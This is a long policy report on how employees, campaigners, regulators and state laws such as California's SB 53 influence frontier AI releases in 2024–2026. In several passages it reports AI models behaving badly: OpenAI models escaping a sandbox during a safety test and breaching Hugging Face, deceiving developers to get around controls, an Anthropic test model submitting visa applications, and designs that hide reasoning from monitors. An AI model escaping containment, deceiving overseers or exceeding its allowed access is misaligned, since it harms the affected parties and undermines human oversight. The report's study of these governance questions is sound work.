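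Public pressure changes a deployment only when the company restricts, delays or withdraws something it would otherwise have offered. Often the company instead answers with a statement, which requires little of it. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on preventing long-term disaster from advanced AI, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, replied that it was fine if reaching their safety bar pushed back releases, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). They named no model they would hold back.

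### Children's chatbots and sexualised images

Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, restricted minors' use of its chatbots in 2025. It is not a frontier developer, but many teenagers used its chatbots. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its characters. In April 2025 Common Sense Media, an American group that advises parents, recommended that nobody under 18 use AI companions. In September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, ordered Character.AI and six other companies to explain how they protected children. On 29 October Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats by 25 November.

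Parents and campaigners therefore acted first, but Character.AI restricted these users only after a regulator became involved, and a day after two senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. The company attributed its decision to news reports and to feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents. This doesn't show how much each of them mattered, though the restriction is close to what Common Sense Media had recommended six months earlier. Unlike most campaigners, Garcia also had a legal claim of her own.

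Governments played a larger part in the case of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In August 2025 the Consumer Federation of America and other groups asked the FTC and state attorneys general to investigate Grok's "Spicy" setting, which produced sexual images and videos. No comparable restriction followed. Around the end of December, large numbers of users of Musk's social network X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, including some children. India's technology ministry ordered X to fix the problem on 2 January 2026, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted the company within days. On 9 January, X limited Grok's image tools on the network to paying users.

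Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation. On 14 January X announced it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing, but reporters later found they could still obtain sexualised images. That day, a coalition of women's and child-safety groups published letters asking Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. The letters came after X's first restriction and are unlikely to have caused the second. X changed Grok when governments threatened to punish it, although the groups had spotted the danger early.

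### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

The best-known staff action of 2026 was "Pacing the Frontier", a letter appealing to the US government. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed it on 28 July, about a week after OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the Hugging Face breach. They feared that AI systems would soon do most AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control. They asked Washington to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for slowing progress across the industry.

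They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that many people in the industry think a slowdown may become necessary, but no company thinks it can slow down alone. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, adds that the companies want neutral, government-backed rules that bind everyone at once, with a way to verify that a slowdown is happening.

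The letter was only partly an act of dissent, since the signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. When the GitHub user akrolsmir saved the list on the first day, it had 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, quotes an estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed by that evening, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its AI laboratory. These shares are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn, and they include many employees who do not build models.

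Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter within a day or so. This was easy because the signatories wanted something from the government and nothing immediate from their employers. OpenAI's endorsement refers to a need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects advanced AI to destroy humanity unless people stop building it, complained that the wording was too soft. The phrase "address emerging risks" could mean repairing today's security failures or preventing human extinction. Mowshowitz agrees that the text is ambiguous but thinks this was sensible because it let people with very different views of the danger sign.

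When OpenAI slowed some of its training three weeks later, it did not credit the letter. Pachocki's signature shows that a senior scientist at OpenAI already took the problem seriously, so the letter and the slowdown may have had the same cause. The phrase spread faster than the policy, and by early September the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws were also calling on the companies to "pace the frontier", in a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026).

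### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher who trained new models at Anthropic, went much further than the letter on 8 September. Announcing his resignation on X, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that could improve itself. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reports that he also urged workers across the industry to "call for different conditions". He thought rival companies might need a formal agreement on pace, or a temporary ban on some capability improvements.

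Coxon had moved to Anthropic earlier in the year because of its reputation for safety, and he still thought its efforts were sincere, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal. But he had concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people at a wide range of tasks unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

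About 100 million people saw Coxon's posts, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei and Altman made their pledges to admit outside evaluators. The timing suggests his resignation may have hurried them. But Amodei had already backed the idea of pacing in July, and neither company is known to have attributed its pledge, or any change to a model's release, to Coxon. If he did influence them, he helped outsiders examine the companies' work more closely but did not stop any of it.

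Outside evaluators had also influenced Coxon. He told the Wall Street Journal that METR's report on the Hugging Face breach had shocked him, and he resigned within days of reading it. So evaluators who can't make a company act may still affect it by convincing its staff.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. All three had spoken publicly about the dangers of AI. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Wang had helped popularise the idea of "pacing".

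The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, which the Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. During the summer, Balesni had campaigned inside OpenAI against model designs that would hide more of a model's reasoning from the people monitoring it. He discussed a proposal for an industry-wide agreement with a board member and a senior executive. He says OpenAI authorised him to speak to Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, and that he sent Greenblatt a version of the proposal without company secrets. Greenblatt later helped METR investigate the breach.

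On 1 September the news site The Information reported that a new technique made Astra more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later the company dismissed all three. Greenblatt denies that he gave The Information any confidential material.

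The three published their accounts on 8 October. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, only orally and without details, that it fired him for "the way I communicated with METR", although he was the company's technical contact for METR's investigation. Balesni wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". OpenAI told Wang that it fired her because she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She replied that she had once needed this access for work and had asked the company to remove it, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company.

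OpenAI answered the next day that the researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also said their letter had left out a serious breach of trust, which it did not describe. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces the statement, in which the company says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI told the Journal that it had not approved Signal for such conversations, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

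OpenAI and the three researchers agree that contact with outside safety researchers was part of the matter, but they disagree about whether the three passed on any secrets. OpenAI has published no example of one. The three can't easily prove their innocence either, because the messages that might have cleared them have disappeared. Korbak calls disappearing messages ordinary security practice in Silicon Valley, which is plausible, but an employer looking for a leak would naturally find them suspicious.

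Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who commented believed the researchers, largely because of OpenAI's record. In April 2024 the company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. OpenAI had told him exactly what he had done wrong, and the explanation made the company look worse. Mowshowitz suspects this may have influenced how it handled the 2026 case. OpenAI's bad record is a reason to doubt its explanation, but it can't establish what happened in 2026.

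Whatever the true reason, the dismissals may discourage other employees from talking to evaluators. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to do so. In their letter, the three urged OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators, to preserve its ability to monitor models' reasoning, and to let its safety researchers talk openly with those elsewhere. OpenAI said it agreed. It signed agreements with four assessors in November, but the letter probably didn't prompt them, because OpenAI was already finalising contracts in early October.

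Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, took up the case on 29 October. They asked Altman to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information, and to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November. They also raised a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), the executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. If this is right, the employees warned the right people early, and it made no difference. Casar's group had no power to force a reply, and OpenAI does not appear to have published one.

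### What employees may say and what protects them

Employees of AI companies can often publish frightening opinions without losing their jobs. On 10 September Balesni posted that he worked at OpenAI and thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. The next day Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* quotes both posts. OpenAI says it fired the three employees for mishandling sensitive information, and that opinions like these had nothing to do with it.

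In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). That June he and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues" (quoted in The Hill).

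Confidentiality agreements still generally cover the evidence behind an opinion, such as a model's design, unpublished test results or internal messages. An employee who thinks a launch is dangerous can say so, but usually can't show the public why. The company can answer with a reassuring statement, which outsiders have little evidence to judge. Federal law lets an employee disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law, but it gives no similar protection to someone who sends the secret to a journalist or a private evaluator like METR.

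Ordinary whistleblower laws have the same gap, because they mainly protect people who report lawbreaking, and a dangerous release may be legal. California's AI safety law adds some protection, but late amendments narrowed the group of people who qualify, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a company that they reasonably believe has broken federal law on AI or failed to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. Chuck Grassley, the Republican chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to speed it through in late September 2026. It was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*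 (2026).

The bill might not have helped Balesni and Korbak much. It protects reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and certain people inside the company, so it could have covered their internal warnings but probably not private messages to Greenblatt.

Even a protected employee may struggle to show why an employer dismissed them. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed adult mode. According to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, the company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false". Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case. Most American employers can also dismiss people without giving a reason.

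Clear company rules would solve part of the problem without a new law. The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, so that staff know what will get them fired. The terms OpenAI agreed with Apollo Research in November are clearer, but they still let only approved staff talk freely.

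## Washington: voluntary commitments and who is invited to shape them

Worried employees and campaign groups can also take their case to the federal government, which can act against a company without its agreement. Their chance of being heard depends on which bodies officials set up and whom they invite. The Biden and Trump administrations have made different choices, but both have relied heavily on promises that companies could break without penalty.

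### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

In July 2023 President Joe Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies, including a promise to have their models tested internally and externally. That October he signed an executive order that imposed testing and reporting duties on AI developers, as Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* recounts. The text issued by the White House also required agencies to consider the views of academics, civil society and labour unions "as feasible", which gave these groups a way to contribute but let each agency decide how much to take their views into account.

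NIST, the federal standards agency, housed the new AI Safety Institute and a consortium of organisations that would help write guidelines for measuring AI. The first membership list (NIST, 2024) includes Amazon, Anthropic and Bank of America, as well as Apollo Research, BABL AI and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. The consortium grew from about 200 members to more than 280, but it is hard to tell what any of them achieved. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST had not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments.

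President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and later that year his administration turned the institute into CAISI. By May 2026 CAISI had voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and that month it announced expanded ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Hatheway objects that CAISI presents itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government and concentrates on national-security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Little of that work would be relevant to an organisation worried about privacy or false information.

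The consortium also survived, but on 29 May 2026 NIST removed "safety" from the consortium's name and gave it new aims, including promoting American AI technology. Six task groups now work on subjects such as draft testing standards, templates for documenting models, and chemical and biological security. NIST expected their work to resume in earnest in August. No task group has the job of reviewing a company's model before launch, so members can influence a release only indirectly, through standards that an evaluator might later apply.

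NIST wants new members of its AI Consortium to have "relevant technical capabilities", which a software firm can show more easily than a tenants' union. It screens applicants, accepts only organisations, and makes existing members sign an amended agreement. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, that agreement limits what members may say publicly about the consortium to one prescribed statement. Members who plan to publish an outside article, such as an op-ed, should send NIST the draft for clearance. NIST has a good reason to stop companies from using its name in advertisements, but the same rules would make it hard for a civil-society member to say publicly that it thinks the consortium has ignored it.

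### Did public comments change federal policy?

People who could not join the consortium could still answer a request for comments. Biden's order led to one on how the government should treat models whose developers publish the weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another agency in the Commerce Department, took comments from 20 February to 27 March 2024.

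*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared this consultation with one in Australia and one in Colombia. NTIA received 326 comments, including 241 from individuals, 30 from companies and 17 from nonprofits. It announced the request in the government's official journal and in speeches at Washington think tanks, but it held no publicised roundtables and did not work with civil-society organisations to reach more people. The notice contained nine main questions and 52 sub-questions, but most commenters answered only a few, and some seemed confused by them.

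The researchers concluded that the respondents were insiders rather than the broad public. This is hard to verify, because 81 of the individuals gave no name.

Aaronson and Moreno then looked for evidence that NTIA had used the comments it received. In a speech on 21 March, NTIA's head, Alan Davidson, said the agency had "listened to concerns", but he did not say what they were, and the comment period still had six days to run. NTIA's report to the White House in July mentioned the consultation but did not show how the comments had influenced the report. Aaronson and Moreno therefore found that the agency had informed, consulted and acknowledged the public, but had not been "responsive".

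The study can't show that the comments had no effect, since officials may have changed their minds without recording why. NTIA's report advised the government to monitor open models but not to restrict them for now. Many supporters of open models wanted this, and the study found that anonymous commenters strongly favoured open models. But officials may have preferred that policy anyway, and nobody has traced it to a particular comment.

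Australia's government answered the public much more fully. It held roundtables and an online town hall, then published an interim response that matched concerns from the submissions to planned measures, including a temporary expert group to help design safeguards. Aaronson and Moreno still didn't rate Australia as responsive, which seems harsh. NTIA could have published a similar response without giving commenters any power over its conclusions.

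American law did not require NTIA to respond to public comments, because the agency was preparing a report and not a binding rule. The distinction matters more now that Washington handles frontier models mainly through voluntary arrangements, which don't require officials to respond to the public either.

### Government review before release

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary federal review of frontier models before release. Weeks earlier he had abruptly withdrawn a previous version when technology executives were already at the White House for the signing, according to *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026). The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model. Some industry officials wanted 14, and the signed order allows up to 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive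 Order* (2026). The change followed a specific industry demand and moved toward it, but it is not a clear case of influence because no one involved has confirmed the reason.

The order gave agencies including the Treasury, NIST and the National Security Agency (NSA) 60 days to work out the details, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). On 4 August the White House presented the result to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and a few other companies. The White House did not plan to publish it, so most of what outsiders know comes from people familiar with the briefing. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the process is meant to work.

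First, the director of the NSA decides whether a model falls under the framework. The model reportedly has to be closed (its developer keeps the weights private), "state-of-the-art" and a risk to national security. Nolan's source said the framework does not clearly define the last two conditions, and the government may classify the tests it uses to apply them.

A developer that chooses to take part then hands over a nearly finished model for up to 30 days. Officials from several parts of the government examine it in a high-security environment that logs all access. The company's own employees may have only limited use of the model during the review, which could reduce the danger from internal use. The order also lets selected "trusted partners" have the model before everyone else so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. Nobody has published the list of partners.

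The reviewers cannot formally stop the launch. The order expressly rules out any licensing, preclearance or permit requirement, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. In practice, a company would take some risk by ignoring their objections. That same month, OpenAI put off the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and an export-control order took two of Anthropic's models offline. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". That may be too strong, since companies can decline to enter the process, but officials have ways to delay a release, and the public doesn't know what would lead them to do so.

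Outside groups have no part in the review. The government promises participating companies confidentiality and nondisclosure (NTD, *Trump Signs AI 'Cyber Defense' Executive Order*, 2026), so the public may never learn what reviewers found in a model. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, complained in August that the framework was secret: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." The organisations that asked the following month for the framework to be published wanted only to be informed.

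Open-weight models also appear to fall outside the framework. Their developers avoid the review, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved. This gap is a serious safety problem because a developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them.

### The Accord and its auditors

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Accord. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of its single page. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

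1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent external "auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls work.
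4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside assessors, and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

The Accord sets no penalty for a company that does none of this. Trump called it "morally binding", and the text leaves open whether Congress or regulators should make the steps compulsory "over time". The Associated Press notes in WSVN's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that some signatories already did part of what they promised. OpenAI's board, for instance, had a safety committee long before September.

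Under the Accord, each company chooses its own auditor. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that assesses companies' security and AI controls. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could therefore hire the firm that helped design its controls, agree on a narrow set of questions, receive a favourable report and still meet the same commitment as a developer that paid for a thorough investigation. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their business ties and independent checks on their work. Schellman sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain customers from such rules, but the Accord's text clearly has the gap she describes.

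Publicly traded American companies also choose their own financial auditors, but under three protections that the Accord lacks: the law bars those auditors from selling many other services to the same client, a public board inspects their work, and investors can read their opinion in the company's annual report.

Under the Accord, the auditor's findings go to the board committee. The company doesn't have to publish them, send them to the government, or let outsiders suggest what the auditor should examine. A rights group therefore has no standing. The word "evaluator" leaves room for nonprofits like METR, but they gain a role only if the company picks them. The Accord also mostly names severe dangers, so a company could comply without asking an auditor about discrimination or users' mental health.

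Biden's voluntary AI commitments show how quickly such promises can weaken. After Trump won the 2024 election, a reporter asked 16 signatories whether they would keep their commitments. Only some explicitly said yes, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*. The companies had made progress on some promises, such as security testing, but it was unclear whether the White House was the reason.

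### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who will coordinate federal AI policy. Five days earlier he had ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the group. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the FTC, Emil Michael, who oversees technology at the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* adds that Michael was once an executive at Uber and Kupor a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. None of the four comes from a consumer group, a union or an independent evaluator.

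Trump did say the Force would engage with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, AI companies and the operators of critical infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). This is the clearest invitation to outside groups in current federal policy on frontier models, but it is vague. The announcement named no groups and did not promise that the Force would publish their views or explain why it rejected them.

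The Force has 120 days to study the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do. That period began when it adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, so the deadline is about 12 February 2027. At that meeting the Force asked the president's science advisers to report on three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". An outside group might be able to raise an issue like unfair treatment by an automated system under the third area, but the other two concern severe risks.

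The Force has given the companies a much more definite role. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on carrying out the Accord. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) quotes Clayton telling CNBC that officials were "in dialogue with those frontier labs". Michael is building a system for laboratories to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks to the government. In October the leaders told companies they would not tolerate late reports or inadequate fixes. Their first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The reporting system could give officials early evidence against a release, but Stan describes it as a system for the laboratories and mentions no role for an evaluator or employee who knows of an incident the company has not reported.

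On 3 December officials met the six signatories and agreed on deadlines. Each company would form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for implementing its internal controls by 31 December. The companies promised to set minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and to "aim" for the board committee to meet by the same day to review compliance. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports these details and mentions no outside group at the meeting. The Force does not appear to have announced a similar meeting with public interest or religious organisations.

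The dates let outsiders check whether a company has an auditor by the new year. But the companies are to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor might use that month to point out weaknesses in a draft, or it might equally have to accept whatever standard its client writes. The public will have trouble telling which happened unless the company publishes both the standard and the auditor's opinion.

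### The FTC and existing law

Ferguson's agency, the FTC, has powers that the Accord lacks. It can act against unfair or deceptive business practices and has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) expects the FTC to compel executives to testify and companies to hand over documents. Investigators could obtain internal test results that a company has never shown to an outside evaluator.

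A company can break the law on deception by telling customers something important that isn't true. If a developer announces that an independent auditor has checked its controls when no real check took place, the FTC might treat the statement as deceptive. A voluntary promise can therefore acquire some legal force. The law is much less certain to help against a company that honestly describes a dangerous model and releases it anyway. The FTC would have to show that the release was unfair, which generally means that it causes or is likely to cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the benefits.

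The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has restricted the use of AI before. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to stop using facial recognition for surveillance for five years, after the FTC accused it of wrongly flagging customers as shoplifters. By then the technology was already in use and the harm had happened. Investigating after the fact is a slow way to influence the launch of a frontier model, though the prospect of an investigation may make a company more careful.

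Anyone may send the FTC a complaint, as the Consumer Federation of America did over Grok. The agency doesn't have to open a case or explain a refusal, and private groups can't sue under the FTC Act. Its investigations are usually confidential, so a group that supplied decisive evidence may not learn for years whether it mattered. Still, complaints can cover a wider range of harms than CAISI's tests or the Accord, and those about fraud or harm to children fit the agency's ordinary work.

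### The argument over self-policing

The administration's main argument is that the United States leads in AI because it has not held its companies back. The preamble to the White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, credits this lead to the industry's talent and to a refusal to impose "overly burdensome regulation". Clayton fears losing the lead to another country. "The risk of not being first is high," he said, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). Trump also points to the growth from AI investment, and says the companies understand that they have to police themselves. For similar reasons, his administration has tried to stop states from writing their own rules.

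Ferguson instead warns that companies may use safety fears to lobby for regulations that give them an anti-competitive "moat". A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can pay for lawyers, auditors and months of testing, while a start-up may not survive the delay. On this view, the government should punish bad conduct under existing law and leave the market open to new competitors.

This worry is reasonable, but it also applies to the administration's own arrangements. Six large companies signed the Accord and agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that this may raise antitrust concerns, and that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. Smaller and open-source developers told Nolan they feared that a framework written with a few dominant firms would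 entrench those firms. Thierer, who generally opposes heavy regulation, expects the closed process to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach. A published framework, open to comment from start-ups and civil society, would address much of this concern without adding duties for developers.

Critics who want more regulation say that companies should not be trusted to judge risks to other people. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that hacking incidents like those of 2026 would have greater consequences as models improve. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wants legal liability and regulation because, he argues, the American public is harmed by the unsafe decisions companies make while racing each other. For example, OpenAI executives reportedly dismissed warnings before the Hugging Face breach.

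Hatheway wrote in May, before Trump signed the order, that a federal review without consequences would not amount to oversight. She objected equally to intelligence officials and technology companies designing it together. She would rather have independent institutes at universities and nonprofits test models before and after release. The institutes would have their own computing power and public or charitable funding. They could examine privacy and false information as well as national security, and would publish their results. This would give outside researchers a much firmer position than the Accord does, though Hatheway does not explain what would oblige a company to hand over an unreleased model.

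The FRONTIER Act, a bill with sponsors from both parties, could create such an obligation. Like the Accord, it includes independent third-party evaluation, internal risk management and stronger corporate governance, but it would make them law. It would also move oversight to a civilian-led framework. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, argues that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Congress was still considering the bill in late October.

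## American state law and state attorneys general

A company faces no penalty for ignoring the Accord, but if it breaks California's frontier AI law, the state can ask a court to fine it up to $1 million for each violation. New York and Illinois have similar laws. State attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, can also sue under much older laws on consumer protection, charities and public nuisance. Most attorneys general are elected, and campaign groups can petition them directly.

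### What SB 53 requires

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and imposes its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks, which *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025), a legislative committee's summary, describes as risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, the framework must cover internal governance, the protection of unreleased model weights and incident response, and the company must review it every year. Before releasing or modifying a frontier model, a developer must also publish a report on what the model can do, what it is for and what the risk assessments found.

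According to the committee's analysis, SB 53 only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage these risks. It sets no safety standard, so a company could admit that it hardly uses outside evaluators and still comply. But a large developer has to follow the framework it publishes, so the attorney general can now enforce promises that used to be voluntary. The developer may still rewrite the framework if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days, so the law would not stop a developer from dropping a pledge, as Anthropic did with its pause wording.

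Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Members of the public can report incidents to the same office. Large developers also send it regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and the office keeps these summaries confidential.

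The law also protects employees who warn the authorities or their managers of a catastrophic danger, but only if their job is to assess or manage such risks. These employees can sue an employer that retaliates. Only the attorney general can sue over the other duties, so a rights group that finds a company breaking its framework has to persuade the attorney general to act.

Three advocacy groups, Encode AI, Economic Security Action California and the Secure AI Project, helped to write SB 53 as its sponsors. In California, a bill's sponsors usually help to draft it and lobby for it. SB 53's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, had already tried a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required independent audits and forbidden developers to release models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice.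 Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), proposed a "trust but verify" approach, and Wiener drew on it for SB 53.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before it passed. The company already published most of what the bill required, so the law would require little change from it and would bind competitors that published less. Newsom signed the bill only after the legislature had softened it to overcome industry opposition, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. An earlier version would have required annual independent audits from 2030. The final law contained neither the audits nor the limit on releases that the sponsors had wanted since SB 1047.

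### The first year of SB 53

The breach of Hugging Face was an early test of SB 53, and OpenAI did not have to report it. According to KQED, a company generally has to report an incident only if it kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and OpenAI's models escaped during a safety evaluation. It is arguable whether that exclusion applies, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill and had not asked the models to leave the test environment. Even if it does not apply, the state would have had to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk.

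OpenAI disclosed the breach anyway, after Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked. KQED found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed that a model had escaped containment. Their competitors may have had no such incidents, or may not have disclosed them. Even a report under SB 53 would have gone to the emergency office, not to the public. Wiener told KQED that he still considered the law strong but did not think the work was finished.

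*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in November 2026, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Regulating too early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed. The law therefore lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence and allows public bodies to check it.

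The Carnegie researchers want California to have more and better evaluators, because "verify" means little if nobody can check a company's claims. They also want the state to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, a lesson of the summer of 2026, and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They note that officials still have to decide, for example, how detailed a framework must be and which incident reports deserve attention first.

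They regard the law as a "critical first step" and credit it with inspiring the New York and Illinois laws. Some of them have inside knowledge of the subject and a stake in it, so they were unlikely to reject the whole approach. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped lead the group that proposed "trust but verify" and now works at Anthropic, another of the writers has joined the emergency office that receives the incident reports, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.

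Americans for Responsible Innovation criticizes the law more harshly in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). The group objects that SB 53 gives officials no legal authority to respond quickly if a disclosure reveals an imminent catastrophe. An official who read an alarming report about an unreleased model could ask the company to delay its release, or could look for another law to use.

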